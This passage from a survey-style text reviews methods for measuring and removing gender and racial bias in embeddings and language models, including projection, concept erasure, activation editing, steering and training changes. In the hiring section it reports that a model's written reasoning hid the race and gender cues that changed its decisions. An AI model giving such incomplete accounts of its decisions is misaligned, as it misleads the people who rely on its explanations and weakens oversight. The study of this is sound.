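The proof requires a perfect fit, which real embeddings do not have. It also requires the edit to remove every difference between the chosen pairs, not only the single direction that fits them best. The vectors must keep their original lengths, which contain information about co-occurrence. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors to length 1 before editing them and usually removed one direction, so the theorem does not strictly cover their procedure.

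Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. A text could associate nurses equally with "he" and "she" and still describe nurses as caring far more often than it does engineers. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may not match the one between "man" and "woman", so removing one difference does not necessarily remove the other. They suggest that this may explain why the clustering still worked. The theorem and the clustering result are therefore compatible, but "unbiased" has a much narrower meaning in the theorem than in ordinary speech.

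### Erasing what a classifier can find

Later methods search for whatever gender information remains instead of relying on chosen pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers and applies a cutoff. INLP then removes the direction the classifier used and trains a new classifier on what is left, repeating these steps until the classifier does no better than guessing. In the toy example, another round would find the third number and remove it. On the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, INLP roughly halved the gender gap in occupation classifiers' errors, but accuracy fell by 5 to 6 percentage points when the classifiers used word embeddings or BERT.

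Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a way to erase an attribute in one step, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It makes the groups' mean vectors equal. Any weighted sum of the numbers then has the same average in both groups, and standard training of a linear classifier can do no better than to ignore the vector and give everyone the same probability. For two groups, the edit is

edited x = x − g(x) × δ

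Here δ is the difference between the groups' means, and g(x) is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, scaled so that its average is 0 overall and 1 higher in one group than in the other.

Suppose the vectors for women's biographies have a mean of (3, 2) and those for men's a mean of (1, 2), with equal numbers of each, so δ is (2, 0). If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, g(x) is half the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 2. The edit then moves a woman's biography from (4, 5) to (2, 5) and a man's from (1, 3) to (2, 3). LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that equalises the means, so when the coordinates are correlated, g(x) uses both, and the vectors move less on average than if the edit set the first coordinate to 2.

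Two groups with equal means can still be told apart. If three women have the value 0, a fourth has 4 and four men have 1, both groups average 1, but a cutoff at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight people correctly. Standard training would not find this cutoff, but someone looking for it could. Groups with equal means can also differ in spread. If women's values are −2 or 2 and men's are −1 or 1, squaring the values separates the groups perfectly.

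After INLP, a linear classifier sorted gendered words correctly only 49% of the time, but a small neural network, which can learn non-linear functions, was still correct 85% of the time. A language model's later layers are also non-linear, so they may still be able to use gender information after INLP is applied to an earlier layer.

### Hiring gaps that appear in realistic contexts

Researchers seldom have a label for each of a language model's activations, which makes methods such as LEACE harder to apply. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a simpler edit on models making hiring decisions. They first needed a prompt that produced a gap between demographic groups. They gave three commercial models and four open models just over a hundred real résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns, and asked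 whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

With a basic prompt, the racial gap in the open models was below 2 percentage points. Adding a job location and a description of Meta's culture from its careers page produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the commercial models and raised the gap in Mistral Small from 2 points to 11. The largest gap across the main settings was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning removed the gap in the Meta setting, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

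Karvonen and Marks suspected that remarks about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted those passages. Part of the explanation may be the acceptance rates, which for the open models were between 86% and 95% with the basic prompt and between 40% and 83% with the realistic one. A slight advantage for some names can't change many decisions when nearly everyone gets an interview, so the added context may have exposed a preference the models already had.

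The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. It noted a military background and poor formatting both times, but treated them as minor for Williams and as reasons to reject Baker. Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but the overall gap of 10 to 11 points was not.

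### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point along the directions for race and gender. They found these directions with a separate set of short, artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and credit. They used the following procedure for each attribute at each layer.

1. Average the model's activations over the prompts about each group, which gives two mean vectors.
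2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Take the inner product of u with each group's mean, and call the midpoint of the two values b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with

edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

The model applies this edit at every token and every layer, subtracting one such term for race and another for gender.

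Suppose the two means are (5, 5) and (2, 1) and the standard deviations are equal. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The means' inner products with u are 7 and 2, and b is 4.5. An activation of (4, 2) has an inner product of 4 with u, so the edit moves it by 0.5 to (4.3, 2.4). Projection to zero would move it by 4 to (1.6, −1.2), which is far from both groups' means. In early tests, projection to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

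The edit worked in all four open models, leaving gaps that were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
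|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias. That cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate. Even if the racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have increased the overall rate by only about 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general.

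Another experiment used anonymous résumés that mentioned membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though its race direction came from prompts that did not involve these universities. A university's name can also suggest prestige or region, so the edit's success is the best evidence that the models were responding to race.

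These experiments give good evidence that the directions help to cause the gaps, but they do not show that the edit erases race. Because u is calculated by dividing by standard deviations, it usually does not point exactly along the difference between the groups' means. The means can still differ after the edit, and a linear classifier might still detect the difference. The experiments also do not show why the models used race, because an employer who treats race as a proxy for ability and one who simply prefers some groups would both stop favouring any group if they could no longer perceive race.

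### Race subspaces that work in one setting

Other researchers have found that edits transfer much less well. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applications to universities and employers. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names. The paper measures bias on a scale from 0 to 50. The score is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each profile, one for each group, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, averaged over the profiles and multiplied by 100.

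They did not average activations to find race. They trained a search for a subspace, a set of directions, that works like a switch for the applicant's name. The search takes two applicants, a source and a target, and computes

edited target = part of the target outside the subspace + part of the source inside it

The method adjusts the subspace so that the edited model gives the answer it would have given if the target prompt had contained the source prompt's name. In Gemma, the best subspaces produced that answer 84% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These subspaces had 500 dimensions, out of 2,048 in the full activation, and were found in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt.

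To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over all races. This lowered Gemma's bias score by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. Afterward, Black applicants had the highest admission rate (63%) and white applicants the lowest (58%), so the edit shrank the gap and partly reversed it. In Llama, the edit worked for admissions but not for hiring.

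They then tried the subspace for admissions in three new settings.

| Setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

The lower scores are misleading. With the bulleted list, the edited model rejected about 96% of applicants, so its acceptance rates could differ little by race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the whole activation with an average lowered the score almost as much as editing the race subspace did, which suggests that the subspace itself contributed little. Nguyen and Tan count the transfer to hiring as a success, but removing a random subspace also lowered the hiring score, from 7.3 to 4.0.

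The method may partly explain the contrast with affine editing. A subspace trained to change the final answer could capture how a name affects one particular decision rather than race in general. Karvonen and Marks found their directions without using the models' decisions, edited every layer and worked with much larger models. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

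### Editing single neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's output. If a few neurons caused most stereotyped behaviour, researchers could switch them off and leave the rest of the model alone. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, looked for such neurons just before the layer that chooses the next word. They first found the words that made a model most certain about a person's group, such as "nurturing" for gender in Llama 3.1 8B. They then estimated each neuron's contribution to that certainty:

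contribution = the neuron's value × the average slope of the certainty as the neuron goes from 0 to that value

A neuron with a value of 2 and an average slope of 0.3 contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A second version measures how much each neuron contributes to differences between the words the model predicts for different groups. In both versions, the researchers fixed the neurons with the largest contributions at a constant value.

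The second version nearly eliminated the preference for stereotyped answers on WinoBias, a test in which a model chooses pronouns for people in various occupations, but left most of it on StereoSet's gender items. On WinoBias, Llama 3.1 8B made the stereotyped choice rather than the opposite one 62.6% of the time before the edit and 50.5% after it. On StereoSet's gender items, the stereotype score fell from 77% to 70%. On BBQ, the model's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 54.5% to 74.5%, while its accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 91.2% to 89.0%.

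Lin and colleagues also show that a damaged model can look fair, just as a model that wrote random words would show no stereotypes. An earlier neuron method reduced the WinoBias gap in Llama 3.2 3B from 91 points to 0.25, but the model then chose a word other than the two pronouns 13% of the time. Its language score on StereoSet's gender items also fell from 98% to 66%.

Probes are another way to look for such neurons. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained probes to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites using a model's activations. The probe for Llama 3.2 1B was right 80% of the time, and removing about 5% of the neurons reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the most influential neurons in the model itself lowered the model's StereoSet score only from 58.2% to 57.7%.

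D'Souza suggests that many neurons carry the same information, so the model can use the others when some are edited. A new probe might then find the stereotype again, just as new probes do in INLP, which therefore needs several rounds. The original probe may also have learned to detect unpleasantness instead of stereotypes. StereoSet's stereotyped sentences often contain a negative word, such as "dirty", where the opposite sentence has "clean", so a probe could sort many of the sentences without any information about groups.

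Editing neurons can also work less well for one kind of decision than for another. In *Breaking Down Bias*, removing neurons effectively reduced racial bias, but removing those chosen for financial decisions was much less effective in commercial ones.

### Lower gaps overall, larger gaps within occupations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector that pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, found that this can hide a bias. They showed models pictures of a man and a woman in the same occupation and asked, for example, which one was the doctor. Since both were, a fair model should choose each equally often. For each occupation, they calculated

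gap = share of stereotyped choices − share of anti-stereotyped choices

Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in an average. If a model picks the man in 70% of the pictures of doctors and 70% of the pictures of nurses, the gap is +40 points for doctors and −40 for nurses. The average is 0, even though the model picks the man more often for both occupations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute values of the gaps, which gives 40 points in this example.

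They compared two edits on Gemma 3 12B. Contrastive activation addition adds the difference between activations for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples, here to push the model away from the stereotype. Their own method, direct steering optimization (DSO), learns by trial and error how to scale and shift individual neurons. For each occupation, it penalises whichever kind of answer the model gives more often, stereotyped or anti-stereotyped, and rewards the other kind. The last column of the table shows accuracy on pictures in which only one person had the occupation.

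| Edit | Overall gap | Average gap within occupations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 26.5 | 95.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 8.2 | 30.9 | 90.3% |
| DSO | 10.0 | 15.0 | 95.4% |

Contrastive activation addition more than halved the overall gap, but the gaps within occupations grew by 4.4 points. Applying the same correction to every occupation probably helped where the model was following stereotypes and overcorrected elsewhere. The increase is less than twice its standard error if the two measurements are independent, so it could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that those gaps shrank, and a developer who looked only at the overall gap would have concluded that the method worked.

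DSO reduced both figures in this model without lowering its accuracy. The reduction in the gaps within occupations was expected, because DSO trains on those gaps. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, however, DSO at full strength cut the average gap within occupations from 25.8 points to 8.7 but lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 80.0%. A weaker setting cut the gap to 15.4 points, with an accuracy of 95.7%. In a text-only test of whom a pronoun refers to, the edited Qwen2.5 3B gave a "don't know" answer to 46% of the questions that had a clear answer, up from 14% before the edit.

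### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a vector into a few features from a long list, then rebuilds the vector from them. Each feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, so a natural way to remove gender is to switch off the gender features before rebuilding. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tested this on image vectors from CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. They measured how far the gender balance of search results differed from that of the whole collection, with 0 meaning no difference. This standard method raised the figure from 0.114 to 0.260, although with a margin of error of 0.154.

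Their alternative uses the features only to find a gender direction, then removes that direction from the original vector by projection. This lowered the departure to 0.035, but it also made the vectors much worse for identifying hair colour in the group with the lowest accuracy. A gentler version lowered the departure to 0.079 without this loss. Ordinary projection worked better than the more elaborate standard method. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether removing one bias made another worse, a problem researchers have seen elsewhere.

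Karvonen and Marks tried using race and gender features inside language models to predict which models would become biased in realistic contexts. Models in which more of these features affected the decision seemed to develop larger gaps between groups, but there were too few models to be sure. The features did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### When removing race may backfire

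These edits are all based on the assumption that a model treats groups more equally when it represents them less. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where the opposite seems true. After training to follow human values, language models looked unbiased in direct tests but showed more bias in word associations. They were also less likely than models without this training to represent race in their early layers when the context was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that when a model does not represent a prompt as being about race, it also fails to apply what it has learned about avoiding racial bias. Steering the models to represent race more strongly reduced the bias.

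This result can be reconciled with the hiring experiments. If post-training teaches a model to favour Black people whenever it detects race, removing race from its activations will shrink a gap in their favour, as Karvonen and Marks found. In a word-association task with the labels "black" and "white", a model may read the labels as colours and repeat the unpleasant associations that "black" has in ordinary text. Removing race would leave those associations in place but could remove the caution that keeps the model from expressing them. If this explanation is right, the same edit could make a model fairer in hiring decisions but less fair in word association.

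## Experiments with training data, training and instructions

Editing activations changes a model after it has learned its associations. Researchers can instead change the training text, the training objective or the instructions the model receives, which changes its vectors indirectly. Changing the mix of pre-training sources had mostly small and inconsistent effects, so some methods rewrite the training text.

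### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* gives the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", which is copied with "she" in place of "he". If every sentence in a text is copied this way, "doctor" appears equally often near both pronouns, and embeddings trained only on that text should not associate it more with either.

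The method depends on its list of words to swap. If the list omits first names, "nurse" can stay close to "Mary" and "Julia". Swapping also produces sentences such as "he gave birth". In languages with grammatical gender, such as French, other words in the sentence may have to change too.

For the survey, Meade and colleagues gave BERT, GPT-2 and two other models extra training on swapped sentences from Wikipedia, and compared this with four other methods. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model during extra training. INLP and SentenceDebias remove directions from the vectors. Self-Debias finds the words that become likely when the model is prompted to discriminate, and makes them less likely in the real answer. The table shows the results for gender in GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

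| Method | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs score | Perplexity | StereoSet language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 | 91.0% |
| Swapped text | 64.0% | 56.9% | 35.3 | 90.4% |
| Dropout | 63.4% | 57.6% | 37.4 | 90.4% |
| INLP | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 | 91.6% |
| Self-Debias | 60.8% | 56.1% | 31.9 | 89.1% |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1% | 56.1% | 65.5 | 87.4% |

Swapping did not reduce either stereotype score in GPT-2. In BERT, it lowered both by about a point, but the average effect size on the SEAT gender tests rose from 0.62 to 0.72. In GPT-2, swapping and dropout had almost the same effects on SEAT. Both raised the gender average from 0.11 to 0.48, and they lowered the religion average from 0.38 to 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. Both methods include extra training on Wikipedia, so that training may explain more of the change than the swapping does.

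SentenceDebias brought the StereoSet score closest to 50% but more than doubled the perplexity. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get the ideal score of 50%, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model. As a rough estimate, if the damaged model chose at random on some items and as before on the rest, its lower language score would imply random choices on about 9% of items. That would reduce the stereotype score only to about 61.5%. But the language score measures whether a model can reject nonsense, which is easy, so the damage to finer distinctions may be greater.

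When the researchers then trained the debiased models on ordinary language tasks, most did about as well as the original models. The researchers suggest that this further training restores useful information that debiasing removed. It might also restore stereotypes.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to recover a protected attribute such as gender from the first network's vectors. The first network learns to do its own task while making the adversary fail, by minimising

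loss = task error − λ × adversary's error

where λ (lambda) sets the importance of hiding the attribute. Suppose that λ is 1 and that an adversary reduced to guessing has an error of 0.69. Vectors with a task error of 0.30 and an adversary's error of 0.40 have a loss of −0.10. Vectors with a task error of 0.35 that leave the adversary guessing have a loss of −0.34, so training favours them although they are slightly worse for the task.

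Even if the adversary cannot find the attribute, another network might, just as a small neural network could still recover gender after INLP had stopped linear classifiers from doing so. Hiding the attribute can also conflict with the task. Suppose that half of a set of biographies describe nurses, 90% of them women, and half describe surgeons, 20% of them women. Anyone who knows the occupation can guess the gender correctly 85% of the time, so vectors that identify the occupation perfectly cannot hide gender. One solution is to give the adversary the true occupation and penalise the first network only for what its vectors reveal about gender beyond what the occupation already does.

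### Before and after post-training

Post-training changes much more than a model's stereotypes, so its effects are hard to isolate. In the sentence-pair tests by Yahia and colleagues, overall scores stayed about the same through all three stages of post-training. In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, the model wrote about women more often after each stage.

Gadhia and colleagues also asked for stories with the worker's gender stated in the prompt. Post-training made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was only 0.27 standard deviations after training on example answers and was not significant after the later stages. A model can therefore write about women more often while still describing them more uniformly.

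Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They found that post-trained models are less likely to represent race in ambiguous contexts. Some of their 9,232 prompts asked directly how far the model agreed with a racial stereotype. Others asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

| | Before | After | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
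| Agreement with stated stereotypes | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Stereotyped word matches | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that post-training amplifies the hidden bias, but it may have made an existing association easier to express without strengthening it. The base model has not learned to follow instructions, and both of its figures are fairly close to what random answers might give. The increase also depends on the ambiguous labels. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made stereotyped matches only 38.5% of the time.

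A hiring experiment in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) has a similar problem. Age bias in an OLMo model worsened significantly after training on example answers and hardly changed in the two later stages. But this first stage also increased the influence of applicants' qualifications the most. When a model's answers become less random, everything it responds to will seem to matter more, so the example answers may not have taught the model anything about age.

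Preference training often uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices how to score answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five of them on StereoSet. All five favoured the stereotyped option for gender and the opposite one for religion. On a scale where negative numbers indicate a preference for the stereotype, one model scored −0.560 for gender, −0.315 for professions, +0.289 for race and +0.416 for religion, but its overall score was nearly neutral at −0.037. The paper infers that current preference data counteract racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. The wording of the items could also favour one option, so checking this inference would require testing the same models before they learned from the preferences.

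*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention in their written reasoning. Across six models, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. The paper suggests that safety training may overcorrect, and that a clean test would compare a base model with a post-trained version whose training data were otherwise identical. The OLMo stories come close to such a test and are consistent with overcorrection, but a model that writes about more women would not necessarily hire more of them.

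### Letting the model reason first

Having a model reason before it answers doesn't change its training data or weights. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave models the word-association task of Bai and colleagues, with and without reasoning. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, each 50 times per model. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotyped association.

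| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The share of words that Claude matched with the stereotyped group fell from about 79% to 59%. The OpenAI result is less clear because it compares two different models. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so the researchers told it to think step by step. Neither Llama nor Gemini changed significantly.

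"Selectively" in the paper's title refers to a second experiment, which used words that have no connection to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near words for bad things, such as "damage", and "restore" near words for good things, such as "peace". Without reasoning, the models tended to match words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any model, which suggests that it does not weaken all associations learned from co-occurrence.

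Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets some models apply norms from post-training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt. It had almost no effect on the associations about skin tone and weight, whose labels, such as "dark" and "thin", have many uses unrelated to people. A model may not apply a norm about race if it processes "dark" as describing a room. But the second experiment used only eight such words and far fewer runs, so it could have missed a small effect.

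### Why swapping fails for the individual

Someone who uses a commercial model cannot retrain it, but could apply the idea of swapped text by having a program rewrite each application with a randomly chosen gender before the model judges it. Cotta and Maddison (2024) explain in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* why this does not guarantee the same decision for the same person.

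A model can be trained on so many rewritten examples that it learns to ignore gender. When it makes a decision, it is no longer learning, so the result depends on one or a few rewritten texts. Rewriting a woman's biography as a man's involves guessing his clubs, sports and career breaks, and those guesses depend on what the original reveals. At best, random rewriting makes acceptance rates equal across the whole population.

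| Accepted after rewriting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants | 60% | 80% |
| New applicants | 40% | 20% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% |

The overall rates match, but an experienced woman would have had a better chance as a man. In Phelps's model with unequal reliabilities, the groups likewise have equal averages, but equally able people receive unequal treatment.

Cotta and Maddison therefore propose stratified invariance. It requires that, for every value s of some further information S,

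P(accepted if a woman | S = s) = P(accepted if a man | S = s)

If S is experience, the groups' acceptance rates must be equal within each of the first two rows of the table. If S contains nothing, only the overall rates must be equal. If S contains everything else that affects the decision, each person must get the same decision whether they are a woman or a man. The choice of S therefore determines how close the guarantee comes to the individual. Under certain assumptions about cause and effect, researchers can check the condition with ordinary data by comparing the groups' acceptance rates within each value of S.

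To approximate this condition, a language model removes every sign of the attribute from the text, then adds a randomly chosen value for that attribute and makes its prediction. It usually does this three times and takes a majority vote. When S is unknown, the model has to guess it. In one test, the model decided whether a biography described a nurse or a surgeon, and S was the true occupation.

The method reduced the largest gap between groups in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. The best of six instructions to avoid bias did so in 14, and step-by-step reasoning in 13. On a standard measure from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by no more than 0.05 on average and by 0.10 in the worst case. Each gap came from only 200 examples, so single results are uncertain, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. The method's weakest assumption is that a language model can write a realistic version of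 the same person with a different gender, because the model's training text almost never contains both versions.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

These methods all try to make a model respond less to group membership. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, by Wang and colleagues, argues that this is sometimes the wrong aim. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may consider only Jews for executive director. In medicine, adjusting predictions for race can help correct for worse data about some groups. The researchers reviewed 37 existing benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups alike.

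Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. The researchers use two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

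contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. Random answers would give one-third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Post-training improved both in the five models that the researchers could compare with their base versions, so post-training does not simply teach models to ignore groups.

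Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in almost every case. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could reverse its answer when told to be fair. Some of this drop comes from models following the instructions, because one of the four told the model to answer as though it had not seen any protected characteristics, which makes a question about women's share of a job impossible to answer. Instructions that encouraged distinctions between groups led models to make more of them, including where they were wrong.

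The factual questions are stronger evidence, because someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the "correct" answer about management analysts, and the researchers accept that users may choose different values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. On the four sets about values, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. The models evidently have more of this ability than their usual answers show. But a model that always distinguished between groups would also score well on this measure, so contextual awareness has to improve as well.

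### What it costs to ignore a real difference

In Phelps's model, an employer who ignores group membership estimates ability less accurately. Groups A and B are the same size and have mean abilities of 60 and 50, with a variance of 90 within each group. This employer uses the overall mean of 55 for everyone, which moves each estimate by (1 − r) × 5 points, where r is the reliability of the test, and adds the square of that amount to the average squared error.

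An employer can also make the opposite mistake. If both groups average 55 but the employer believes the averages are 60 and 50, the estimates move by the same amount, and ignoring group membership would remove the error.

| Reliability of the test | Error with correct group means | Error after either mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 90 | 115 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.25 |

Ignoring a true 10-point difference increases the error by 28% when the employer knows nothing else, but by only 3% when the test is good. Believing in a 10-point difference that doesn't exist increases the error just as much.

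Requiring equal results reduces accuracy more than ignoring the group does. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues used instructions and examples to bring models closer to demographic parity, which means giving positive predictions to each group at the same rate. One of their tasks was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They report better parity with high overall performance. But suppose 40% of men and 20% of women earn that much, in a population with equal numbers of each. Any predictions with equal rates must then be wrong for at least 10% of people. Equal rates may be a reasonable aim when a prediction decides who gets a loan, but they would be false as a description of who earns what.

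In hiring, there is a good case for accepting some loss of accuracy. If the difference between the groups comes from earlier discrimination or from employers' own beliefs, as in Coate and Loury's model, equal treatment may reduce it. The loss of accuracy calculated from today's averages would then be temporary.

The case against ignoring group differences is strongest where doing so harms the person being judged. If medical records are less informative for one group, a doctor who ignores this may give that group's patients worse care in order to treat everyone equally. In lending, people who get loans they cannot repay are harmed too. An employer can often avoid much of the conflict between equal treatment and accuracy by collecting better information about each applicant. A doctor who has to decide today may not have that option, and should use the group difference if the evidence for it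 is good.
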